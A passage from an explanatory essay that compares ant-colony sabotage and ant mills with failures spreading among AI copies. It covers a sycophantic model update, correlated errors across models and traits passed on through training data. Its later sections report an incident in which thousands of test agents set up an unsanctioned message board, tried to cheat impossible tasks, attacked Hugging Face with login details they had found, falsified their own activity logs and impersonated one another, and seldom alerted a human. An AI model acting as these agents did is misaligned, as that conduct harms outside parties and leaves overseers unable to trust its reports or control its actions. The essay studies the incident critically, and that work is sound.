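With 32 saboteurs, the warning scent increased food collection by up to 57 times, and more than 96 percent of the honest ants found food at least once, but the colony still collected little more than a third of what it would have gathered without an attack. The result also depended on the patience settings. When these were poorly chosen, the ants warned each other off good trails too, and each collected only one to five loads.

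The defence failed when half of the colony were saboteurs and their scent never evaporated. The warning scent did evaporate, so the honest ants could not build up enough of it to outweigh the false trail, and they ended up in a ring around the nest. Without any warning scent, the same attack had kept almost all the honest ants from bringing food home. The reported averages work out to 229 ants bringing home 230 loads in total across 20 runs with 512 honest ants each.

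The saboteurs in these runs never laid warning scent. If they had laid it on the trail to the real food, they could have used the defence itself to starve the colony. Any defence of this kind, including one in which AI agents flag misleading messages for each other, needs some control over who can issue a warning.

### Why a real colony would be harder to starve

Several assumptions make the simulated colony more fragile than a real one. The most important is probably that its ants can't remember routes. About 130 honest ants found the food before the trap closed around the nest. Real foragers could have returned to it from memory, and fresh scent from their trips back to the nest might have led others out of the trap.

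The simulated ants also cannot combine their marks to outweigh a saboteur's, because when two ants mark the same spot, the model keeps only the stronger mark. Fifty honest ants that walk the same path therefore leave no more scent than one ant whose mark is equally strong. On a real trail, marks add up, which would help the honest majority once enough of them had found food. But Argentine ants also mark the ground on the way out, so those that followed a false trail might strengthen it.

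Aswale and colleagues justify making their simulated ants follow the trail partly by citing a 2021 study by Wenig, Bach and Czaczkes, which they take to show that ants cannot learn to resist a trail. But its title says that ants "can learn to ignore but not avoid" pheromone trails, and an ant would only need to ignore the false scent to escape the simulated trap.

The saboteurs also have unusual advantages. They start out facing the food, never run out of scent, and no nestmate recognises them as a threat. A real intruder would normally have the wrong colony odour, and a nestmate whose behaviour had changed would have the right odour but still need a large supply of scent. The colony also has only one food source, whereas a real one may have several in different directions.

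Real ants have some defences that the model leaves out. Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding paths with a repellent, much like the simulated warning scent. *Regulation of Ant Foraging*, a 2020 review, reports that black garden ants lay less scent on trails that are already strong. This could slow the growth of a false trail if misled ants were adding to it.

The field trials also suggest that real ants are harder to starve than simulated ones. Two years of flooding cut foraging in the Japanese gardens by around 70 percent but apparently left the population unchanged, whereas 32 simulated saboteurs cut food collection by more than 99 percent. The comparison is loose because flooding hides trails while saboteurs create false ones, and no field trial has tested false trails on this scale.

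The assumptions may be more realistic for simple robots, which may have no memory of a route unless their designers give them one. Aswale and colleagues point out that a robot could also lay a false trail because of a fault. *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem* (2022) studied malicious members in swarms whose robots pool observations to reach a shared opinion about their surroundings. For future work, it proposes studying saboteurs that learn to avoid detection or to corner other robots so that they explore less, and testing its defences on physical robots.

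## How army ants become trapped in ant mills

Army ants can become trapped without any poison or false scent. In an ant mill, popularly called a death spiral, a group cut off from its colony keeps following its own scent for hours or days. The ants follow the trail and each other, as they do on any raid, but the path leads back to where it began.

### How a loop forms

A mill usually starts when a group becomes separated from its colony. Couzin and Franks (2002) report in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* that army ants readily form mills when a moderate number of them lose contact with the colony in a confined space. Researchers can cause this separation in the laboratory, and in the field it happens during exceptionally severe rainstorms, which could wash away part of a trail and leave a group with no scent to follow.

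The group's path then has to close on itself. In a round dish or jar, the wall bends the path into a circle. In the open, the cause of the first full turn is less clear. Army ants are reluctant to walk far on unmarked ground, so a group that wanders in a curve may meet the scent it laid a few minutes earlier and follow it.

Once the path closes into a loop, every ant in the group walks on a scented trail and adds to the scent. Under Deneubourg's choice rule, nearly every ant choosing between a well-marked path and an unmarked one takes the marked path, so few leave the loop.

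The last condition is that nothing from outside interrupts the circling. On a normal raid, ants meet nestmates carrying prey and come across fresh trails to new prey. They also seem to have a sense of direction. Couzin and Franks report that outbound and returning ants made to turn round on a raid trail soon resumed their original direction, with or without contact with other ants. That sense may be of little use in a closed ring, which leads neither to prey nor to the nest. Conversations between AI copies can also settle into a loop when nothing new comes in, though no scent keeps them in it.

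### The first reports

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler described an ant mill in his 1910 book *Ants*. He was keeping army ants of the species *Eciton schmitti* in captivity, and they circled for nearly two days until some of them left the ring. Popular accounts often credit the first description to the naturalist William Beebe, who wrote about a mill in 1921.

Pine processionary caterpillars, which follow each other along a silk thread, can get stuck in a similar way. In the 1890s, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched them circle the rim of a large plant pot for about a week. They escaped after some of them strayed over the side and laid thread there for others to follow.

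Beebe's mill was in British Guiana, now Guyana, and he identified the ants as *Eciton burchellii*. Retellings tend to leave out that, the day before, Beebe and his companions had broken up the colony's nest beside an outhouse at his research station and killed about three quarters of the ants with chemicals. The survivors still raided a small wasp nest late that afternoon, but by night they were wandering with no apparent direction.

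At six the next morning, Beebe found a broad column of ants heading for the beach. He traced it back to the outhouse, then followed it down to the sand, through undergrowth and a hollow log, and back to the outhouse. The two ends of the column met on a fallen log a few feet from the old nest. In many places the ants ran six abreast. Most carried eggs or larvae, so the colony was apparently trying to move to a new home. Beetles and flies that live among army ants circled with them.

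Beebe measured the loop at 1,200 feet, or about 366 metres. He timed the loaded ants at 2 to 2¾ inches a second and wrote that each would need about two and a half hours to complete a lap. At that speed, however, a lap would take only one and a half to two hours. The ants may have stopped often, or Beebe may have miscalculated. Later accounts repeat his figure of two and a half hours.

Heavy rain at noon nearly emptied the path for an hour, but the column re-formed when the sun returned. The ants were still circling at midnight. By the second morning, many had weakened and dropped what they were carrying. Beebe did not give a finishing time, but he guessed that an ant had circled about 15 times. That would take about 37 hours at his stated lap time, or 22 to 30 hours at his measured speed.

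The loop broke when only a thin single line of ants remained. One exhausted ant strayed from the circle along the beach and confused the ants behind her. Several followed her scent, and the rest gradually left the loop and followed them into the jungle. Beebe did not count the ants or the dead, and he did not know whether the survivors would regroup.

The loop must still have been very large. If the colony had the normal 150,000 to 700,000 workers before the poisoning, about 40,000 to 175,000 survived, though some of them may never have joined the loop.

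Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) quotes Beebe's description but says that "there's no way to break the cycle" and that the ants march until they die. Both the end of Beebe's account and Wheeler's ring contradict this.

The third well-known report is by T. C. Schneirla, an American psychologist who studied army ants for most of his career. In *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (1944), he described a mill of *Eciton praedator*, now called *Labidus praedator*, in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. He could offer only a "probable" explanation of how the circle had started. He compared the mill with Wheeler's ring, processionary caterpillars and schools of fish, which sometimes swim in circles.

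Schneirla is also an important source for the claim that mills are fatal. In a 2003 essay on army ants, the biologist Frédéric Delsuc cites Schneirla's 1971 book for the statement that separated workers run in a densely packed circle "until they all die from exhaustion". Some mills may well end that way, but ants escaped from the ones that Wheeler and Beebe described. There are too few detailed reports to say what proportion of mills kill all the ants in them.

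### Forty ants in a circular trough

Field reports begin when someone notices a mill, so they contain little about how the trail changes as the ants circle. Franks and colleagues measured this in their 1991 study of *Eciton burchellii* raids. They put 40 ants in a 0.75-metre circular trough and recorded their running speed and direction.

The ants' speed rose significantly over time in three of the four mills, and the increase in the fourth was not significant. A speedup would be expected if each lap adds scent and army ants run faster on a stronger trail, but the ants may also have sped up partly because they were recovering from being handled. Four mills are a small sample.

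The team also found that the ants' response to a trail halved after about 132 minutes. If the scent fades at that rate and the ants lay it steadily, a new ring would reach half its final strength after 132 minutes and three quarters after about four and a half hours. Each lap strengthens the trail at first, but the scent soon levels off at an amount that depends on how many ants are still laying it.

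This may help explain why Beebe's loop lasted so long and then broke so easily. At a lap time of about two hours, an ant's mark would have lost roughly half of its effect before she reached it again, so the trail stayed strong only if other ants kept marking it behind her. The trail could have survived the hour of rain at noon because scent loses only about a quarter of its effect in an hour, though rain could also wash it away. By the end, few ants were left to renew the trail, and a single straggler's scent was enough to draw others off it.

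In the trough, Franks and colleagues found a significant majority of ants running one way in only 16 of 44 counts, whereas popular descriptions usually have all the ants running the same way. Sixteen is still far more than the two or so counts expected if the ants had picked directions at random and the test used the usual 5 percent threshold. Some of the other 28 counts could have had a smaller majority, because at that threshold a count of all 40 ants needed at least 27 running the same way.

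Army ants running on a closed path may therefore form a single rotating stream. They may also circle in both directions for some time, getting in each other's way, but they stay on the ring in either case.

### How ants in a ring come to share a direction

Couzin and Franks built a computer model that shows how a shared direction can develop. They put 50 simulated ants on a 50-centimetre stretch of trail and joined its ends, so that an ant leaving one end re-entered at the other. Each ant turned toward whichever antenna detected more scent and away from any ant that came too close. The ants started at random positions, some facing each way.

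Eventually, slightly more ants happened to be going one way than the other. Ants in the minority then met more oncoming ants than those in the majority, and each near-collision could turn an ant around. As more of the minority turned, it became harder for the rest to keep going against the traffic. This is positive feedback again, but it works through collisions rather than scent, and the direction that wins is random.

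Whether the simulated ants agreed on a direction depended on how sharply they turned to avoid each other and how wide an area they could sense ahead. If they turned too slowly, an ant reversed only after repeated collisions, and the trail became congested. If they turned too fast, their directions never became coordinated. A narrow field of perception left them insensitive to ants ahead, and a wide one made them dodge ants they would never have hit. They agreed on a direction when both settings were between these extremes. Couzin and Franks concluded from video of real *Eciton burchellii* that the species falls within the range that also keeps traffic moving best in ordinary raids.

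The trough was less crowded than the simulated trail, where each ant had an average of only one centimetre of path. Ants in the trough may therefore have met too rarely to force each other into one stream every time. That would explain why the 44 counts differ from the model, but nobody seems to have tested the same trough at different densities.

The model also does not explain how a ring forms, grows stronger or breaks up, because Couzin and Franks started with a closed trail whose scent did not change. It explains only how ants already on a ring come to run together.

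More scent might, in one respect, make it easier for ants to leave a mill. Couzin and Franks simulated single ants on trails of different strengths and found that the ants followed trails of intermediate strength furthest. Very strong scent saturated their antennae, making them more likely to turn sideways and walk off. Real army ants weave very little on a trail, which suggests that they make few such mistakes. Couzin and Franks think this accuracy helps a species that relies almost entirely on scent to stay with the swarm. It would also make it harder for ants to leave a ring by accident.

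### Mills without a ready-made ring

In other simulations, the ants or other agents form the loop themselves. In *Spontaneous trail formation in populations of auto-chemotactic walkers* (2021), each agent leaves scent and lines up with the scent others have left. The agents formed fairly straight trails when they aligned moderately, but when they aligned very strongly, they could also follow kinks and bends, and eventually complete circles.

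Large mills formed only when the agents were both crowded and strongly aligned. One mill of more than 2,000 agents rotated beside a long-lasting trail for some time and then absorbed it. None of the field reports describes a mill drawing ants off a working raid in this way. Agents that left one side of the simulated world re-entered on the other, so a group could not disperse into open ground.

A mill can also form when trails carry more than one scent. *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* (2015) simulates ants that lay one scent while looking for food and another while looking for the nest, with each group following the other's scent. In some arrangements, the two groups followed each other in a loop. These mills could break up on their own, and many ants then reached the food at about the same time because the loop had kept them together.

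In the student research paper *Exploring the Ant Mill*, Das (2017) reached a different result with equations that treat the ants as a continuous flow. In this model, ants tend to follow paths that other ants have used and to keep going in the same direction. The equations have a steady circular solution that resembles a mill, and Das's numerical tests indicated that it is stable.

The difference probably comes partly from how each model treats individuals. An equation for average flow doesn't track individual ants, whereas the 2015 model includes their random movements. Beebe's loop broke when one ant left a much-depleted line, so a model without individuals could easily make a small mill seem more permanent than it is.

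*A General Statistical Mechanics Framework for the Collective Motion of Animals* (2021) simulates a mill that a single ant sets off. This leader walks in a spiral and lays a trail for the first 300 steps. The followers ignore the trail for 50 steps, then head for the nearest part of it and end up in a mill. The simulation sets the leader's path in advance, so it doesn't explain why a real ant would walk in a spiral. It suggests that one misleading trail could be enough to start a mill if every follower obeyed it and had no competing scent, but neither condition holds during a normal raid.

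Mills do not require scent. *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) describes a simulation of animals that avoided very close neighbours, matched the direction of those a little further off, and moved toward more distant ones. The group turned in a ring when the animals were attracted over a long distance but matched direction only with near neighbours. When the researchers gradually changed these distances, the group's formation depended partly on its previous one.

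The models suggest that mills commonly form when individuals are strongly attracted to others or to their tracks and little else influences where the group goes. They do not establish how often real ants meet those conditions. Several of the models were built to produce a mill, so producing one is weak evidence that real mills form the same way.

### Whether a mill can destroy a colony

*A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* repeats the claim that most of a colony can get caught in a mill. The case reports give little support for this in a healthy colony. Delsuc describes foragers separated from the main column of a raid, and Couzin and Franks write of moderate numbers cut off from the colony. A popular account in Discover Wildlife describes "many hundreds" of ants losing touch with the rest, while African driver ant colonies can reach 20 million.

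During a raid, the queen and brood stay in the nest, so a mill of raiders would not include them. A colony of 500,000 workers that lost 1,000 raiders to a mill would lose 0.2 percent of its workers. It would still have nearly all of its foragers and could keep producing new ones.

Beebe's loop comes closest to an exception. It apparently held the remnant of an entire colony, with much of its brood. But people had killed three quarters of the ants the day before, and the poison, the loss of so many nestmates or the breaking up of the nest could have disoriented the survivors. If the colony died out afterwards, the mill would have been only part of the cause.

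Beebe's report suggests that a whole colony might be at risk while it moves to a new site, since the queen walks the same trail as her workers. If the head of the column met the scent of its own tail, she could in principle walk into the loop with them. Beebe does not mention seeing the queen in the loop, and none of the reports describes a mill that caught a healthy colony on the move.

Group size probably matters as well. Reasonable Deviations' *Army Ants*, a set of notes on a 1989 essay by Nigel Franks, contrasts groups of about 100 army ants, which walk in circles until they die, with whole colonies, which solve difficult problems. A group of 100 in an empty dish has only its own trail to follow. A large colony has a nest, brood to feed, incoming prey and many trails, which give its members reasons to go elsewhere, and its returning foragers keep changing the pattern of scent.

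A poison bait or a false trail harms a colony through its ordinary contacts and traffic, whereas a mill requires a group of ants cut off from every source of information except one another. Schneirla's and Wheeler's mills started without any attack on the ants. Beebe's party had tried to poison the colony, but did not know that the survivors would walk in a circle.

Researchers have made ant mills on purpose using only a circular trough. But each trough holds only the ants that someone puts in it, so an attacker would have to catch a whole colony before trapping it this way.

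### Why evolution has not removed the flaw

Delsuc based the argument of his essay *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* on a genetic study that Seán Brady published in the same year. Army ants share several traits, including hunting in groups, moving the nest repeatedly and having highly specialised queens. Brady concluded that these traits arose once, in a common ancestor more than 100 million years ago, and that none of its descendants had lost them. *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* follows Brady in describing these traits as conserved in more than 200 species on two continents.

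On this view, milling is a side effect of following other ants, which army ants can no longer give up. They never hunt alone, so an ant that stopped following the others would be useless. *The rise of army ants and their relatives* (2014) explains that most other ants send out individual scouts to find food, whereas army ants send out up to several hundred thousand workers together.

The 2014 study mostly supported a single army ant lineage, but *Independent evolution of a living bridge*, published in March 2026, cites later research by Marek Borowiec which concluded that the traits evolved separately in the New World and the Old World. If so, the separate origins suggest that hunting this way has large benefits, though each lineage could still have become locked into the habit afterwards.

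In a column raid, only the ants near the front search new ground. The rest follow the same path and add almost nothing to the search. *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* used a simulation to examine how such raids could still benefit the colony. Its explanation is that prey occurs in patches, so a column that reaches a rich patch already has many ants to overpower the prey and carry it home. Couzin and Franks report that a single *Eciton burchellii* raid can bring back more than 30,000 prey items.

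Whether natural selection removes milling depends on how often mills happen, how much each one harms the colony, and what the ants would lose by behaving differently. Rarity alone does not explain why milling persists, because selection could still favour ants that avoided a rare event if it wiped out whole colonies and avoiding it had little downside.

Suppose a colony of 500,000 workers loses 1,000 of them, or 0.2 percent, in a mill once a year. If workers had a greater tendency to leave the trail, suppose the colony would avoid this loss but catch 1 percent less prey all year round. The colony would probably do better with the occasional mill, since worker deaths matter to selection mainly through their effect on the colony's ability to raise new queens and males.

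Following trails less closely might well do army ants more harm than good. Straying can help other ant species find new food, but an army ant that wanders off alone is unlikely to bring home much, because army ants catch large prey by attacking in numbers. Looser trail-following would therefore weaken every raid and help only when a mill formed, which is rare.

Circling may be useful to some animals. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* studied *Symsagittifera roscoffensis*, a worm that needs sunlight. The researchers suggest that its mills pull in worms from the edges until they form a dense mat, where they can catch light on an unstable beach. Nobody has proposed a similar benefit for army ants, and a worker exhausted on a closed trail seems to be simply a loss.

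The main weakness of this explanation is that no one has measured how often mills occur. Schneirla called the one he described unique, and AntWiki notes that he studied army ants for nearly his whole career, so large mills in the open are probably uncommon. But observers could easily miss a small mill, which might last only a few hours on a forest floor after a violent storm, when few people are out looking for ants.

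## Shared faults and spreading messages among AI copies

A poison bait works because ants share food and because their bodies react similarly to the toxicant. Among AI copies, sharing and similarity can each cause problems without the other. In a common-mode failure, many units fail at once because they have the same flaw, even though nothing passes between them. Contagion occurs when a fault spreads from one unit to the next through a channel between them.

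An operator has to treat shared flaws and spreading messages differently. Cutting off communication between copies stops messages from spreading but leaves a shared flaw in place, since copies that have never exchanged a message still have the same weights. Correcting the model removes the shared flaw, but the corrected copies can still act on a false message.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose 1,000 copies each give a harmful answer to 1 percent of questions. If their failures were independent, about ten copies would fail on any given question, and the other 990 might notice. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. In the extreme case, all 1,000 fail on the same 1 percent. The average failure rate is unchanged, but no copy is left to catch the error. Real copies fall between these extremes because their inputs differ and models choose their words partly at random.

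On 25 April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, caused a failure of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fault did not have to spread from one conversation to another, because the same update had changed the model behind all of them.

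OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all. The figure shows how many people one update might reach, but not how many used the altered model or were harmed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, and by 2 May had restored an earlier version through the same channel that had delivered the fault.

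Ordinary software can fail in the same way and be much harder to repair. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software, and those that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running Mac or Linux.

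A fault that disables a machine can also block the channel through which a repair would arrive. Many of the affected computers crashed each time they restarted, so they could not download the corrected file, and technicians had to repair them by hand. OpenAI had an easier task because it controls the computers that run ChatGPT's models, and they were still working.

### Different models with the same mistakes

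Using several models instead of one reduces shared faults only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much the available models differ, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

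On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60 percent of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against about 13 percent expected by chance.

Suppose an operator compares two models' answers and investigates whenever they differ. Of 100 questions that both get wrong, the comparison would expose about 67 if the errors were random, but only 40 at the measured rate of agreement. It would expose only three for two closely related Llama models, which gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions both missed. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than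 99 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to make more similar errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong. But the pattern also appeared in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well applicants suited a job and the researchers compared those ratings with their own.

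The same paper simulates 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. If every firm used one model that always produced the same ranking, the figure would be 75 percent, because all the firms would interview the same people. Not all of these rejections are errors, since different models may rank an applicant low because the applicant is unsuitable.

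These results concern different models, so copies of one model should be even more alike. Mixing models evidently helps, but it gives less protection than it would if the models were independent.

### Traits that pass through training data

A fault can also pass from one model to another when developers train the second on text written by the first. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the text seems unrelated to the fault. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and used the lists to fine-tune, or further train, a "student" model. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

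The mathematical explanation applies when the teacher and student start with the same weights. Giving the teacher a preference shifts its weights slightly, and the shift affects everything it writes, including numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction. Because both models started with the same weights, this change has a similar effect in the student and can give it the same preference.

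Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using variants of the small model Pythia that were trained from different starting weights or with the training data in a different order. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. A run counted as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did.

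| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the bottom row has far more successes than chance would produce, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, but they make a large difference. The typical effect in a successful run was more than 40 times as large between identical models as between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. A few runs between unrelated models still produced big changes, the largest being 61 points.

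How easily the trait spreads also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, in which a written instruction gives the teacher its trait, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. This method also failed to pass on a more complex idea, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular training shortcut that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was typically absent when they trained all the weights. It became strong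 with LoRA or with penalties that restrict how far the weights can move, and more training data also strengthened it.

But Tang and colleagues did get the trait to transfer when they trained all the weights of the small Pythia model, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA goes too far. LoRA seems to make the effect much more likely but not to be necessary for it.

The student may also show the trait mainly in the context where it learned it. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, under an opening instruction identifying the student as ChatGPT. When they later asked it about animals under the same instruction, 97.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves. The figure was 13 percent with no instruction and 0.9 percent with an instruction that named a different model. A developer who tested the student only under a different instruction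 would miss the trait.

This kind of contagion requires training on a model's output. Reading each other's messages does not change the copies' weights, so a trait cannot spread among them this way while they work. It could pass from one version of a model to the next, especially if a company uses an older version to write training data for a newer one that began with the same weights.

### Conventions and committed minorities

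Copies can influence each other much faster through messages, which change what a copy does without changing its weights. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put language models in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They scored points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

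The groups still settled on a single name. An agent that had recently met several partners using one name tended to use it next, which gave its later partners a reason to do the same. Argentine ants settled on one of two identical branches through the same process, but they followed scent, whereas the agents relied on their memory of earlier rounds.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Once there were enough of these, the whole group switched to the new name. The number needed varied widely with the model and with how firmly the group held the old convention. The committed agents never argued for their choice and only had to keep repeating it while the others adapted.

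The experiment is good evidence that a minority can redirect a population of language models through ordinary contact, but the game rewarded agents for following others. The names had no meaning, and an agent that stuck to the old one lost points. An agent with its own reasons to refuse might be harder to sway. Researchers have also shown in test systems that an AI agent can be led to pass on a piece of text to other agents by reading it.

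### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of AI copies influencing each other outside a planned experiment began during a test at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from the logs. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

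OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to test their hacking skills. It intended each to work alone. But a mistake in the test gave many of them impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. All the agents used the same internal software store, and some noticed that they could leave notes for each other there.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The number of agents grew partly by word of mouth and partly because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack that followed were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to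 the public.

On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them on the board. The next morning it found a way further in, and another agent confirmed that it worked. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 percent took part. The overall share was lower, about 700 of the 1,200, probably because some agents had stopped running before the attack began.

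The logs contain examples both of agents infecting each other and of one model independently doing the same thing more than once. On 9 July, an agent set up a mailbox on the board so that others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent set up its own, apparently without knowing of the first, so one model seems to have produced the same idea twice. The idea later spread by contagion when a different agent inspected somebody else's mailbox and copied the format. That agent's recorded reasoning mentions the new convention.

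The message board came back after OpenAI erased it. Agents were already leaving each other messages in June, but on 6 July OpenAI replaced the software store for security reasons, which wiped those messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents had begun a new board, and a few hours later an agent that did not know about it started the one that most agents came to use. The new agents could not read the old messages, so those messages cannot explain why the board returned. But OpenAI has said that its agents had used unsanctioned boards during training since May, so the model may have learned the habit then.

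A technique for falsifying parts of an agent's own activity log spread differently. At least three agents seem to have found a way to do it without others adopting it. Then another agent posted a ready-to-use version, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified something. METR suggests the earlier versions may not have spread because nobody had packaged them for others, though it warns that some of its reconstructed times could be wrong.

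### Orders, motives and refusals

The board had no official leader, but some agents gave a lot of orders. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received a task that originated with it, often through an intermediary. Other agents were the most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

Most agents seem to have joined for reasons other than orders. METR had an AI model read the logs of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and list one or more apparent reasons for each. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents already had a reason to join and learned of the opportunity from the board.

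Some agents did give weight to what others were doing. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Several others took risks for the group, agreeing to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to keep a promise.

Agents also used the same channel to restrain one another. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. After one agent apparently destroyed its own run in an experiment, others warned everyone not to repeat it. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. But such refusals were rare, and the few agents that thought of alerting a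 human did not.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had impersonated another by mistake and set off an action nobody wanted. Any member of the board could issue an order or a warning under any name, the same weakness that saboteurs could have exploited in Aswale's simulated colony. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted keys that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. Signing worked only if readers checked the signatures, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking.

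### What the investigation could not settle

METR calls the board's role in the incident critical, and there is strong evidence that agents acted on what they read there. They used login details and techniques that others had found and posted, and the logs include cases of agents changing their plans after reading a message. The share of board members taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after an agent confirmed the first way in. METR also judges that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's results alone.

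The investigation could not measure how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. Almost all the logs it examined came from agents that had used the board, so there was no group of similar agents without it for comparison. OpenAI had deactivated the main research model, and METR could not run it again. A direct test would give the same model the same impossible tasks with and without a board and compare what it did.

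It is also unclear whether the messages made agents more willing to attack or only gave them the means. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions. If so, training had made every copy equally ready to obey, and requests on the board triggered that readiness.

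Finally, the logs were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found that they made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log they were reading, and could have been deceptive without METR noticing. The investigators could partly check the searches and classifications behind the main counts, but descriptions of the agents' goals are less certain. Kim's results for different models suggest that a copy judging another copy may share its blind spots.

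### When copies reinforce each other

The agents on the board spent days trying to get round a check that apparently did not exist. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce answers the test would accept. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would also examine how they found each answer. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could probably have got full marks by handing in its answer.

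This mistake was partly a common-mode failure, since copies of one model could easily draw the same wrong conclusion from the same paper. The board then helped preserve it. The agent that had started the board told a newcomer with the same task that the scoring was strict, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others around that belief. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so any agent that might have discovered the truth could not easily report back. Unlike ants in a mill, the agents received plenty of new information, but little of it could have corrected this belief.

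A conversation between two copies can resemble an ant mill more closely. Anthropic described an example in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Researchers connected two copies and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. They analysed 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. Most then moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, and many ended in emoji or near silence.

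Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Anthropic had not trained the model to behave this way, and it reported the same pattern in other Claude models. It observed only its own closely related models, so these findings do not show that copies of other models would reach the same state.

Positive feedback is a plausible explanation. If a copy tends to agree with what it reads and take it slightly further, the other copy will do the same with the reply, and a small initial leaning can grow with every turn. A different model might not share the leaning, so it could break the pattern. The system card describes where the conversations went but does not establish this mechanism.

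Giving the models something else to do seems to help. In other tests, Anthropic assigned them specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and about 13 percent of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. A task may bring in enough outside material to keep a conversation from becoming self-referential, although the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

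## Whether one intervention could reach every AI copy

Some writers expect populations of AI copies far larger than the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, and argue that millions of copies working together would be extremely powerful. But copies can work together closely only if they share channels, and a single intervention may be able to reach them all through a shared channel.

### The power of numbers and coordination

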